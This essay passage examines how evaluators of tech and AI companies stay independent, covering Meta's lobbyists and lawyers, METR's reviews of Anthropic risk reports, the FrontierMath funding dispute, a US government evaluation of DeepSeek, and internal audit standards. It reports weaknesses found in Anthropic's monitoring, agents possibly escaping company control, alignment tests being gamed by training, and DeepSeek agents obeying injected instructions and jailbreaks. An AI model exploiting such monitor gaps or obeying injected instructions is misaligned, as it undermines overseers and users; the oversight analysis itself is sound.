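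Ankhi Das, Facebook's head of public policy in India, opposed designating a politician who regularly posted hate speech as a "dangerous individual". A Facebook spokesman acknowledged that she had raised the political fallout but said this was not the only factor in letting him stay. Das later resigned. The Shorenstein Center, a media research center at Harvard, warned that her resignation could absolve Facebook of a wider problem if the company went on trading safety for political and commercial advantage. A Facebook representative had said that the company made policy decisions "on an organizational and not an individual level". This was presumably meant as a defense, but it also suggests that replacing one executive would not have changed much.

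Several colleagues quoted in the memo wanted Facebook to separate the two policy functions. One wrote that sharing a chief with the lobbyists made people on the content policy team feel pressure to make recommendations that suited policymakers. But some employees who replied to the memo disagreed. One thought the company was already removing too much speech, and another worried that following the memo's advice could "hasten our own demise".

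The Journal obtained more internal documents in 2021. According to the Washington Examiner's *Facebook employees pushed for greater censorship of conservative publishers, documents show*, one employee wrote in a message, "We're scared of political backlash if we enforce our policies without exemptions." The documents also showed senior employees restraining junior ones who wanted to act against right-wing publishers. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Working the refs works* (2021), a blog post critical of Facebook, quotes the Journal's caution that the documents "didn't render a verdict" on whether bias influenced the company's decisions overall.

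### Companies that kept the two functions apart

An employee who replied to the memo pointed out that Twitter had separate reporting chains for public policy and content policy. For advertisements, Facebook itself separated enforcement from lobbying. The memo also compares Facebook unfavorably with news organizations, which usually keep editors at some distance from the business side. Business Insider reported that Evelyn Douek, a Harvard scholar of content moderation, likewise called for a firewall and said other platforms had one.

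Under the memo's proposal, lobbyists would maintain relationships with politicians and explain Facebook's decisions to them, but would not take part in decisions to enforce existing rules. A lobbyist who can influence how Facebook treats a senator's posts will get requests for special treatment and can trade favors. The proposal would let him truthfully answer such requests by saying that he has no influence over enforcement.

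Twitter's example shows that a large platform could separate lobbying from content rules, but not that Twitter enforced its rules more fairly, because politicians and advertisers could still pressure its chief executive.

### Facebook's reply and the other executives

Facebook disputed the Journal's account the next day in *Investments to Fight Polarization* (Rosen, 2020). Guy Rosen, the company's vice president of integrity, wrote that the newspaper had relied on a couple of isolated projects and ignored dozens of changes informed by the research. Kaplan said he and other executives had approved some measures to improve civic discussion. Both accounts could be true. An outsider would need a list of all the proposals, with the reason for each decision, to judge how often politics prevailed, and neither Facebook nor its critics published one.

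The record does not support treating Kaplan as the whole explanation, as critics often did. Horwitz and Seetharaman reported that the communications department could also block a project. According to the memo, senior executives, sometimes including Zuckerberg, made the final decision on some prominent posts. Fox News' *Facebook gave companies 'intrusive' access to private messages and personal data*, which includes a profile of Kaplan, reported that he acted with Zuckerberg's backing. Chris Cox, the chief product officer, had supported the work on polarization, but people involved said he lost most of his fights over it. A content policy team with its own chief would still have answered to Zuckerberg.

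Part of the dispute reached a New Mexico jury in September 2026. The state accused Facebook of favoring certain accounts and letting violent or inaccurate posts spread. *New Mexico jury finds Facebook liable for deceiving users about privacy protections* (Schuettler, 2026) reports that the jurors found Facebook liable for deceiving users about privacy, but found that the state had not proved that Facebook lied about removing harmful content. That last finding concerned whether Facebook had misled the public, so it does not show whether the company's lobbyists had won exemptions for anyone.

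### Research on teenagers and the company's lawyers

Facebook renamed itself Meta in 2021, after former employee Frances Haugen leaked its research on teenagers and other subjects. Later disputes were more about what the company's researchers could study and write down, and the people who intervened were mostly lawyers.

In September 2025, current and former employees told Congress that Meta's lawyers had screened, edited and sometimes blocked research on children's safety in virtual reality. Meta replied that the employees had assembled a few examples into a false narrative. The next month, a D.C. Superior Court judge ruled on four documents from 2022 and 2023 in which Meta researchers discussed their lawyers' advice. According to the ruling, *District of Columbia v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, the lawyers had advised researchers to "remove", "block" or "limit" parts of their work. Two of the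 documents concerned findings about teenagers' vulnerability that government investigators might use against the company, and another concerned efforts to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers' mental health.

Conversations between lawyers and clients are normally confidential, but a court can order their disclosure if they served a crime, a fraud or similar misconduct. Judge Yvonne Williams found probable cause to believe that these conversations did, but said she was not deciding whether Meta had committed misconduct. According to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*, Meta answered that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", which does not address studies that were never carried out.

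Other courts have not settled the matter. In January 2026, a federal judge in California refused to apply the same exception to certain Meta documents about research on young users, as Field (2026) reported in *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row*. In July, D.C.'s highest court let the disclosure orders there stand because Meta had not shown a "clear and indisputable" right to block them, according to Law360's *Meta Can't Keep Certain Docs Secret In DC Social Media Row*. Because that standard is demanding, the ruling is not a full endorsement of Williams's reasoning.

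The best-known abandoned study, Project Mercury, became public in November 2025 through a filing by school districts suing Meta. In 2020, Meta and the survey firm Nielsen had asked people to stop using Facebook for a week. According to the filing, those who stopped reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, and Meta ended the project, attributing the result to negative media coverage of the company. Meta said it stopped because the method was flawed. Participants knew they had quit, so their expectations could have affected their answers. But a company that wanted to know the truth could have designed a better study or published this one with a warning. It is unclear who decided to end the project, so the case is weak evidence about any one department.

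Documents unsealed in October 2026 show in more detail how lawyers influenced a different study, a survey of young people that Meta was running with the University of Chicago. *What is design bias in science, and why is Meta doing it?* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes researchers who complained that the legal department was trying to "block or redesign" the survey. They asked whether the lawyers would approve it if it included only questions about social support and positive outcomes. They also understood that the lawyers would reject any longitudinal study, one that follows the same people over time. Researchers could conduct a survey limited in this way honestly and still have no chance of finding harm.

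Cailin O'Connor, a professor at the University of California, Irvine, criticizes the industry's influence on science. Her *It's now official, tech is the new tobacco* (2026) adds that Meta planned to work with the National Academies of Sciences on youth mental health to "get credit" for the assessment and "greatly shape" its questions. The documents also show executives discussing how to turn academics against Jonathan Haidt, a psychologist who links social media to teenagers' distress. Heer (2026), in *Meta Executives Met to 'Get the Academic Community to Disavow' Jonathan Haidt*, cautions against inferring too much from this. Two academics whom news coverage or the documents had linked to the affair denied that Meta had ever contacted them about the subject, and Haidt's research may have weaknesses.

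In an August 2026 trial brought by a group of states, the head of Instagram testified that it was "all news to me" that company lawyers had removed data from a presentation on teenagers' safety, according to Law360's *'News To Me': Instagram CEO Unaware Its Attys Deleted Data*. If so, the edits kept information from Meta's own leadership as well as from the public. Managers can also ignore an unedited warning. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta safety engineer, testified that his concerns about children's safety were ignored, as Wilkins (2026) reported in *Whistleblower Says Mark Zuckerberg Is Only Pretending to Care About Child Safety*. The trial ended without a verdict when Meta settled with 29 states for $17.1 billion, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*.

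Researchers themselves may prefer secrecy. In a separate Tennessee trial that month, a senior data analyst at Meta said that the company should keep its user research internal. An earlier leak had shown him that the research would be "misinterpreted and misrepresented" by outsiders, according to Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury*. A slide written for colleagues can indeed mislead a reader who does not know the method. But the same argument would justify never publishing anything, and Meta could reduce the problem by publishing the method too.

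### How far the comparison with AI testing holds

Kaplan's position was similar to Jack Clark's at Anthropic before the company separated research from lobbying in 2026. Each man was responsible for his company's standing with governments and for staff whose work could affect that standing. It is reasonable to worry about this arrangement because Facebook employees wrote down political reasons for decisions that were supposed to follow a rule.

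But much of the policy department's documented influence was over engineers who did not report to Kaplan. The department could weaken or stop their projects because Facebook had given it a role in reviewing them. Similarly, Meta's lawyers did not supervise the researchers. Moving AI testers out of the policy division would therefore accomplish little if policy staff could still veto a test or rewrite a report.

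Evaluators of dangerous capabilities may also face less outside pressure over an individual result than the staff who applied Facebook's content rules. Those rules affected particular politicians and publishers, who could retaliate when they lost an audience, whereas a test of whether a model can help make a weapon does not single out a politician.

Facebook and AI companies differ most in what they stand to gain from alarming findings. Evidence that Facebook divided its users or harmed teenagers could bring lawsuits and regulation, and many of the remedies would have reduced the time people spent on the site, so its lobbyists and lawyers had good reason to play the evidence down. An AI company, however, can gain customers and political influence by announcing that its model is dangerously good at hacking. Facebook's example is therefore evidence that a policy chief may distort internal findings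 to suit the company's political needs, but not that an AI company's policy chief would hide danger.

That difference may shrink as AI companies face more lawsuits. Meta was already a defendant when its lawyers were advising researchers to remove findings. A test result that shows a dangerous capability could help an AI company lobby in Washington and later be used as evidence against it in court. Its policy staff and its lawyers would then want different things from the same test.

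## Outside evaluators and what they depend on

Outside evaluators don't report to the company's policy chief or its lawyers, but they usually see only what the company lets them see, and they may need its permission to publish. METR, the nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, has worked under several versions of these terms. METR's *Updates*, a dated list of its publications, includes five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026.

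### Agreeing with Anthropic for other reasons

In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against the company's intentions. It reasoned that the models probably had no strong hidden abilities and that the misbehavior it knew about was unlikely to do great harm. It considered severe undetected misalignment very unlikely, based on earlier models, the training process and its own tests. If a model turned out to be misaligned anyway, Anthropic argued, monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the damage. It was least sure of this last claim, and called catastrophic harm from hidden misalignment that pervaded a model's behavior only "somewhat likely to be mitigated".

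METR gave its opinion on October 20 in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Its best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It put much less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would reveal a higher risk if one existed.

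Agreement of this kind can break down with the next model, so readers need the reviewer's reasons as well as the verdict. In an invented example, Anthropic thinks there is a 1% chance that a model is misaligned and a 10% chance that a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe. A reviewer who trusts the alignment work less, but also thinks the model is less capable, puts the two chances at 10% and 1%. Both estimate the risk at 0.1%. If the next model is so capable that a misaligned version would cause a catastrophe half the time, Anthropic's estimate rises to 0.5% and the reviewer's to 5%.

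Jurkovic and colleagues also read examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report, which led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good reasons to omit them, since details of what a monitor misses would help anyone trying to evade it. The omission was still selective disclosure, because readers of the public version would have drawn a different conclusion. METR also had grounds for doubt because one of its staff had spent three weeks earlier in the year attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and had found several weaknesses that were new to the company. In October METR reported that a similar exercise at OpenAI, with a researcher from Redwood Research, had also found new weaknesses.

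For the October review, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could judge its argument but not test the models or the monitors. Anthropic had the right to veto the review but removed nothing from it. METR changed some wording but none of its conclusions.

METR had been harsher in May. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR did not think the report adequately supported Anthropic's February claim that the risk of catastrophe from models automating research and development was very low. Anthropic prepared changes to its argument in response, although METR had no legal power to require them. METR (2026) then published an updated review that took the changes into account.

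### How much faster Anthropic's research was going

In the public version of its August report, Anthropic described the speedup from AI as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The factor of 2 mattered because the company had said in its card for Claude Opus 4.7 that a sustained doubling of speed was the result that would change its verdict on automated research.

The private version was less definite. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate there was just under two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private data that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic's wording was true of the central estimate, but made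 it sound further below two than it was. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on November 5, 2026, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but also thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

On the same day, METR published its own estimate. Most of the team thought that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as three times. The benchmark evidence came from an index that combines many tests into one score, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Under other assumptions about how difficulty is spread across the tests, the estimate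 ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well.

METR also had weaker evidence from informal polls on the company's chat system, in which employees said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR gave this little weight. Brinsa explains that it is compatible with a doubling because a researcher who can set up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait for the computers to run it, and ten quick experiments may produce nothing useful. METR attributed roughly 80% of the increase to AI, but this was a subjective estimate, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on the figure.

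An outsider can check very little of this. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to protect confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted material. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and conceded that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, the Responsible Scaling Officer who helps approve Anthropic's risk reports, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster.

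His argument is reasonable on its own terms, but it leaves the public trusting METR instead of Anthropic. Readers learned that METR had seen the internal numbers and found Anthropic's public wording too mild, which they could not have learned from the company. Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, citing the progress it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

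### Who may look and who may delete

These terms have varied a lot between studies. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025, it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report. METR was outside OpenAI but still subject to the same departments that might have edited an employee's report. Lucas Sato of METR later listed what was removed: details of a checklist on which OpenAI had given METR assurances, some longer extracts from the model's written reasoning, and context about an interim report. He said none of it affected the conclusions.

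| METR's work | What METR could see | Company's power over the text | What the company removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | The model and OpenAI's assurances about it | Approval by communications and legal staff | Checklist details, some reasoning extracts, context |
| Anthropic's misalignment claims, October 2026 | The internal risk report | Veto and redaction | Nothing |
| Anthropic's research speed, November 2026 | Scores of unreleased models, training measurements, interviews | Redaction of non-public information | Most of the most informative evidence |

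The company that gave METR the most access also made the most redactions. This is partly to be expected, because an evaluator who sees only a polished report has little confidential information to reveal. The number of redactions is therefore a poor measure of how open a company is compared with others.

The right to disclose a deletion matters because, if METR had to delete evidence without saying so, readers would mistake the remaining evidence for all of it. For the November assessment, METR could say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. In its first review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2025) also read the drafts with and without redactions, and found that the reasons Anthropic had given publicly justified the deletions on balance. Readers still can't see the deleted text, but they know that someone outside the company has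 compared the two versions.

The company also controls how much time evaluators get. METR's access for the November assessment ran from August 12 to October 29, about 11 weeks. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, although it gave METR more than METR had expected. METR did not ask to use the unreleased models, so it took their scores from Anthropic's records.

Money gives the companies less influence. METR says it is funded by donations, refuses them from employees of the leading AI companies, and has never accepted funding from the companies themselves, though it does use large amounts of free computing from them. In August 2026 it reported commitments of about $71 million over six months. The free use of OpenAI's models for the Hugging Face investigation was worth about $400,000, or 0.6% of that, so METR could have afforded to pay for it.

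But METR cannot buy access to an unreleased model or a private transcript. A company that dislikes a report can decline to invite METR back without explaining why. METR's investigators acknowledged this pressure in their Hugging Face report. METR has still criticized Anthropic, but the pressure could influence which requests it presses hardest or how bluntly it words its findings.

An evaluator can spread this dependence by studying several companies at once. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot study for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined whether AI agents used inside the companies might start operating outside the companies' control. A company that withdrew from such a study would be conspicuous. METR stated that no company had removed anything important to the report's conclusions, except where the report noted it.

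Secrecy also limits internal review at METR. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they discuss it by codename. METR needs to protect companies' secrets if the companies are to keep sharing them, but this leaves few colleagues who can look for mistakes in the most sensitive work.

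### Shared offices and shared beliefs

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. The post quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to recuse itself under the independence rules for accountants, who may not audit people they have lived with or dated. Gyges also argues that METR is too small for the job and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has.

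The disclosed social ties count against METR's independence, though the October and November reviews, which came after Gyges wrote, are hard to explain as favors to friends. People also move between the companies and their evaluators. Beth Barnes, who founded METR and helped write the October review, had worked at OpenAI, as had the economist Tom Cunningham. Former employees know where a company keeps its records and which internal numbers matter, but they may also have friends there or grievances against the company.

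Shared beliefs are harder to disclose than shared offices. METR's stated mission rests on the view that AI may soon surpass people at most tasks and that humanity could lose control of it. Anthropic's founders hold much the same view. A company and an evaluator who share this view will tend to look for the same dangers, and Heidy Khlaaf's complaint that Anthropic neglects ordinary harms could apply to METR too. If Anthropic's staff overlook one problem in five, and a reviewer who thinks quite differently also overlooks one in five, together they will miss only one in 25. If the reviewer overlooks the same problems as the staff, they will miss one in five. The real figure is probably in between.

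METR also has a policy staff and has responded to several government consultations. Its president, Chris Painter, submitted testimony to the Senate in September 2026 on incidents involving AI agents. METR developed an early version of the safety policies that many companies later adopted, so it sometimes judges companies by standards it helped create. This mix of testing and advocacy resembles the arrangement at Anthropic before March 2026. The main difference is that METR has no model to sell and no competitors to hold back. Declaring Anthropic's models dangerous might have helped METR raise money, but it twice agreed that the risk was low.

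### OpenAI and the FrontierMath problems

A small dispute over a mathematics test showed how a secret contract can damage trust in a sound test. In November 2024 Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group, introduced FrontierMath, a set of several hundred original problems that could take a specialist hours or days to solve. No earlier model had solved more than 2% of them when OpenAI announced on December 20 that its o3 model had solved about 25%.

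Around the same time, Epoch revised its paper to acknowledge OpenAI's support. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known that OpenAI commissioned them. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, said in January 2025 that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around the time of o3's launch. He called it a mistake not to have negotiated harder for openness. OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions, but Epoch was holding back a set for its own checks. Besiroglu said OpenAI had made only a verbal promise not to train on the problems and solutions it could access.

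Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025 and got a score of about 10%. OpenAI had tested an earlier version of the model, probably with more computing power, and the set of problems had changed in between. The difference is therefore not evidence that OpenAI cheated, and Epoch's lead mathematician had said he believed the original score was legitimate.

The damage came from secrecy about OpenAI's funding and its access to the answers. In December, readers took FrontierMath for a test that OpenAI was not involved in, and contributors had lost the chance to decide whether to help OpenAI measure its models. Epoch could have prevented most of this with one sentence on the first day saying who had paid and who could see the answers. Nobody showed that the money had made the problems easier or the grading more lenient.

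### Evaluators with a desk at the company

In September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed that each leading AI company give a team of outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trained them. Amodei compared them to the government supervisors who work inside some banks, and said Anthropic would grant this access whether or not its competitors did.

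Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), dated October 15, announced that METR had begun work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR employees received workspace and company equipment. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), published on the French technology site Clubic, emphasized that Anthropic could not veto their conclusions. Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings. The veto was part of the terms for the October 20 review, which METR had agreed to before the announcement.

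A resident evaluator who reads a company's internal discussions every day may come across a problem that no one thought to mention. A visitor has to know what to ask for, and a longer list of questions doesn't remove that limit. METR's visitors to OpenAI, for example, had to notice for themselves that their data was incomplete. An evaluator based at Anthropic in August might have known what its researchers believed about the hacking incidents when the company wrote to Congress.

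The comparison with banks is weaker than Amodei made it sound. Bank supervisors have legal authority, so a bank cannot send them home or redact their findings for commercial reasons, whereas METR's team has only Anthropic's promise. Even bank supervisors can become too close to the institutions they watch. In 2009 David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, studied the Federal Reserve Bank of New York at its president's request and found its supervisors too deferential to the banks. Carmen Segarra, an examiner whom the New York Fed had assigned to Goldman Sachs, secretly recorded meetings in which her superiors urged her to soften a finding about the firm's policy on conflicts of interest. The New York Fed dismissed her in 2012. It denied that her findings were the reason, and a court threw out her lawsuit. But the recordings suggest how working alongside a firm can wear down even a supervisor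 with legal authority.

Anthropic says that independent evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Besides METR, it named the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. In December 2025 Accenture and Anthropic had announced a joint business group and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture employees on Claude. Accenture is too large to depend on Anthropic for its survival, but it benefits when its clients trust Claude. Anthropic was also in early talks with Hugging Face, whose co-founder Thomas Wolf signed the statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" the following month. If those talks succeed, at least one of Anthropic's evaluators is unlikely to be seen as friendly to the company.

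According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that access is not enough and that expertise and repeatable tests also matter. If only six people can run a test and see the model, everyone else has to take their word for the results.

### The British institute

Governments could in principle avoid much of this dependence, since they can pass laws and collect taxes, but so far the two best-known government evaluators have relied mainly on the companies' cooperation.

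Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It has no power to block a model, and a company that has submitted to one test can still decline the next. Several companies agreed at a 2023 summit to let governments test their models before release, but Politico reported in April 2024 that most of them had not yet let the institute do so. In September 2026 Semafor reported that Anthropic had skirted a UK safety review.

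The institute's parent department also wants AI companies to invest in Britain. On the day the government announced the institute's new name, it also announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore using AI in public services. A department that hopes to use a company's models has some reason to avoid embarrassing it. However, the American companies the institute tests are not British national champions, and its published results on Claude Mythos Preview supported some of Anthropic's claims, while the institute pointed out what its tests could not establish. Through the institute, the British government also helps fund METR, a competing evaluator.

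### The American center and DeepSeek

At about the same time, the United States created its own AI Safety Institute within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. In late 2024 the American and British institutes jointly tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release and published the results. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the American body the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave it a more competitive mission, which included assessing foreign AI systems and the state of international competition, and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other governments.

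On September 30, 2025, the center published an evaluation of DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose models anyone can download. The center compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. It ran 19 benchmarks, including some it had built. It downloaded DeepSeek's models and ran them on its own computers, which kept the center's data away from the company.

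The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every test of ability. The gap was largest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks. GPT-5-mini cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. When the center hid malicious instructions in material that an AI agent had to read, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to obey them than agents built on the leading American models. When the center used a common technique for getting around safeguards, that DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The center also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

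Lutnick presented the results as a victory, saying that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind" and that the findings showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". The tests compared one Chinese company with two American ones. They could show that a business would be unwise to let a DeepSeek agent read its email without protection, but not that French or Korean models were dangerous or that every American model was safe.

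One technical critic, Eric Hartford, who develops open models, argued that the center had found no hidden malicious code in DeepSeek's models and had made ordinary weaknesses of downloadable models sound like a foreign threat. An earlier test by the networking company Cisco partly supports him. In January 2025 Cisco tried 50 harmful requests on several models, using an automated method to get around their safeguards. DeepSeek's R1 complied with all of them, and Llama 3.1, a large downloadable model from Meta, complied with 96%. If the center had included Llama, the contrast between Chinese and American models would probably have looked smaller. But the center did include one downloadable American model, gpt-oss, so the difference between open and closed models cannot fully explain its result.

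DeepSeek had reported that its online service filters dangerous requests that the model alone might answer. The center tested the model without those filters. That was unfair as a test of DeepSeek's own service but appropriate for a business that downloads the model, since the filters do not come with it.

The cost comparison was already out of date when the center published it. The day before, September 29, DeepSeek had released a new model that it described as about equally capable and cut its prices by more than half. By the center's figures, work that had cost a dollar on DeepSeek would have cost 65 cents on GPT-5-mini. After the price cut, it would have cost under 50 cents on DeepSeek. Lutnick's claim of dominance depended partly on a cost advantage that had just reversed, though even a careful evaluator cannot rerun everything the day before publication.

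The test of political narratives had a different limitation, because the center checked for the Chinese government's positions but not for American slant. It found the Chinese positions, which is useful to know about a model trained under Chinese censorship, but readers in a third country cannot use the four-to-one ratio to judge which models are the most even-handed.

Later work generally supported the center's concern about security. In November 2025 the security firm CrowdStrike found that R1 wrote code with serious flaws 19% of the time in baseline tests. The rate rose to 27% when CrowdStrike told the model that the software was for a client in Tibet. The center has continued to evaluate Chinese models, and in 2026 it estimated that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier. But it also found V4 Pro cheaper to run than a comparable OpenAI model on most of the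 tests used for the cost comparison, a result that an agency seeking only to promote American products would have had little reason to publish.

The mission may show more clearly in how the center treats weaknesses in American systems. In 2025 it discovered two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that together let an attacker take control of the agent about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one business day, and the public learned of them afterwards from an approving account by the company. Fixing flaws before publicizing them is good security practice, and it benefited everyone who used the product. But the public learned of DeepSeek's weaknesses from a government announcement that quoted a cabinet secretary. Even if the measurements were equally accurate in both cases, the public could still get a lopsided picture.

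In two cases, the tests were sounder than the advice that followed them. The center's technicians measured DeepSeek's faults, and their secretary then recommended American products. Logan Graham similarly followed his team's tests with a request for chip controls.

### Whether evaluation breeds complacency

Some critics think that even an honest evaluator can do harm by making a dangerous project look supervised. A company can point to its outside evaluators when someone demands a law, and legislators can tell themselves that experts are handling the problem. An evaluator who depends on a company for access also has little reason to argue that it should stop building the systems being evaluated. Gyges found the idea of METR as a check on Anthropic so implausible that it looked like an attempt to evade real oversight.

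Cotra (2026), of METR, raises a more technical version of the worry in a personal essay, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Cotra argues that the science does not yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies. An accountant can check a claim about cash against a bank statement. AI companies seldom make risk claims precise enough to check this way, and nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control. A good score on an alignment test may only mean that training taught the model to pass such tests. Cotra thinks outside groups should still aim to do this work, but says the evidence must be open enough for other researchers to debate.

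METR has tried to discourage people from expecting too much of it. It said that its early work on GPT-4 and Claude should not count as an audit, because it had too little access and no right to tell outsiders what it found. It later warned that its method for reviewing Anthropic's risk reports would not hold up if a company tried to game it. But people who repeat METR's conclusions seldom include such qualifications. A headline may report that METR agrees the risk is low, but it will usually omit the main reason, which is that the models aren't capable enough yet.

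The reply to the critics is that companies would probably build the same models without evaluators, and the public would know less about them. METR's findings have also given critics new material, including evidence that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it looked. The summer's investigations do not seem to have made anyone complacent either, since lawmakers kept demanding answers and California sued OpenAI after METR published its account. The complacency argument is strongest where an evaluation replaces a rule that a government would otherwise have adopted, but so far its proponents have not identified such a rule.

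An evaluator can also limit the false comfort by stating how soon its verdict will be out of date. METR's agreement in October applied to the models Anthropic had in July. METR agreed mainly because those models' capabilities were limited, and it estimated that Anthropic was now extending such capabilities about twice as fast as before.

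## Internal audit, where the reporting line is fixed by a standard

Employees see more of a company than an outside evaluator like METR does, but the company can fire them. Internal auditors have dealt with this problem for decades. They are employees who check whether their own company manages its risks properly, in areas from purchasing to computer security. Their professional body, the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), has written rules about whom they should report to and what they should do when an executive pressures them.

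### The board and the boss

Under the IIA's *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024), the head of audit has two reporting lines. The functional line runs to the board of directors, which approves the audit plan and budget, must authorize the head's appointment and removal, and should meet with the head at least once a year without executives present. The administrative line, for matters such as expenses, usually runs to the chief executive. An executive who dislikes a finding can make the auditor's working life unpleasant, but can't cancel next year's audit or dismiss the head of audit without the board's approval.

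The administrative reporting line can also threaten independence. In one of the IIA's examples, the head of audit reports to the chief financial officer and also audits the treasury, which the same officer runs. The IIA treats this as a threat even if nobody has interfered. By the same reasoning, testers who work for a policy chief can still measure a model's hacking ability, but they are badly placed to judge whether the policy division described the result fairly to a government.

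The IIA also presumes that auditors are biased if they review an activity they were responsible for within the past 12 months. It warns companies against judging auditors by the number of problems they find, which encourages them to raise alarms, or mainly by the opinions of the managers they audit, which encourages them to be reassuring. Anthropic's red team was told to publicize its work, so it would need similar protection against being judged by how much attention its findings attracted.

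The protection has gaps. Management handles the head of audit's pay, with advice from the board. The board, management and the head of audit can also agree that one of the usual safeguards is unnecessary, as long as the head of audit records the reason and what replaces it.

### When an executive wants a finding softened

Suppose an internal auditor at an AI company finds that testers spent two days trying to draw out a model's hacking ability, although the company's rules required ten. The head of the product division wants the auditor to call the testing "streamlined" in the audit report.

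The auditor first has to discuss his recommendations with the managers concerned. They may have a good answer, such as that new software did eight days' work overnight. If the auditor and managers still disagree, both sides explain their positions under a procedure set up in advance, and each can attach a statement to the report. The product chief can put his objection on record, but he has no right to rewrite the finding. The head of audit approves the final text, and the standards forbid auditors to omit findings or conceal material facts.

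If the product chief keeps pushing, the head of audit must report the pressure to the board as well, because the IIA lists attempts to suppress or change a finding among the threats to independence. The head of audit must also go to the board if he thinks managers have accepted more risk than the company is supposed to tolerate and senior executives will not deal with it. The directors then decide, and they may side with the product chief even after hearing everything. The head of audit cannot delay the model himself.

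The IIA also requires the head of audit to promptly send a correction of any significant error or omission to everyone who received the original report. AI companies could apply a similar rule to their letters to Congress. Anthropic changed its explanation of its testing incidents a week after writing to lawmakers, without openly correcting the letter.

Internal auditors report to the board and management, not to the public, and they must keep the company's information confidential unless they have a legal or professional duty to disclose it. The standards help an unwelcome finding reach the directors, but not the readers of a system card.

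Executives often try to interfere anyway. Larry Rittenberg of the University of Wisconsin and Patricia Miller of the accounting firm Deloitte surveyed about 500 heads of audit in North America. According to the Wisconsin School of Business' *Internal auditors face intense political pressures to influence findings*, nearly 55% said someone had directed them at least once to omit or modify an important finding, and about 49% said they had been told to stay out of high-risk areas.

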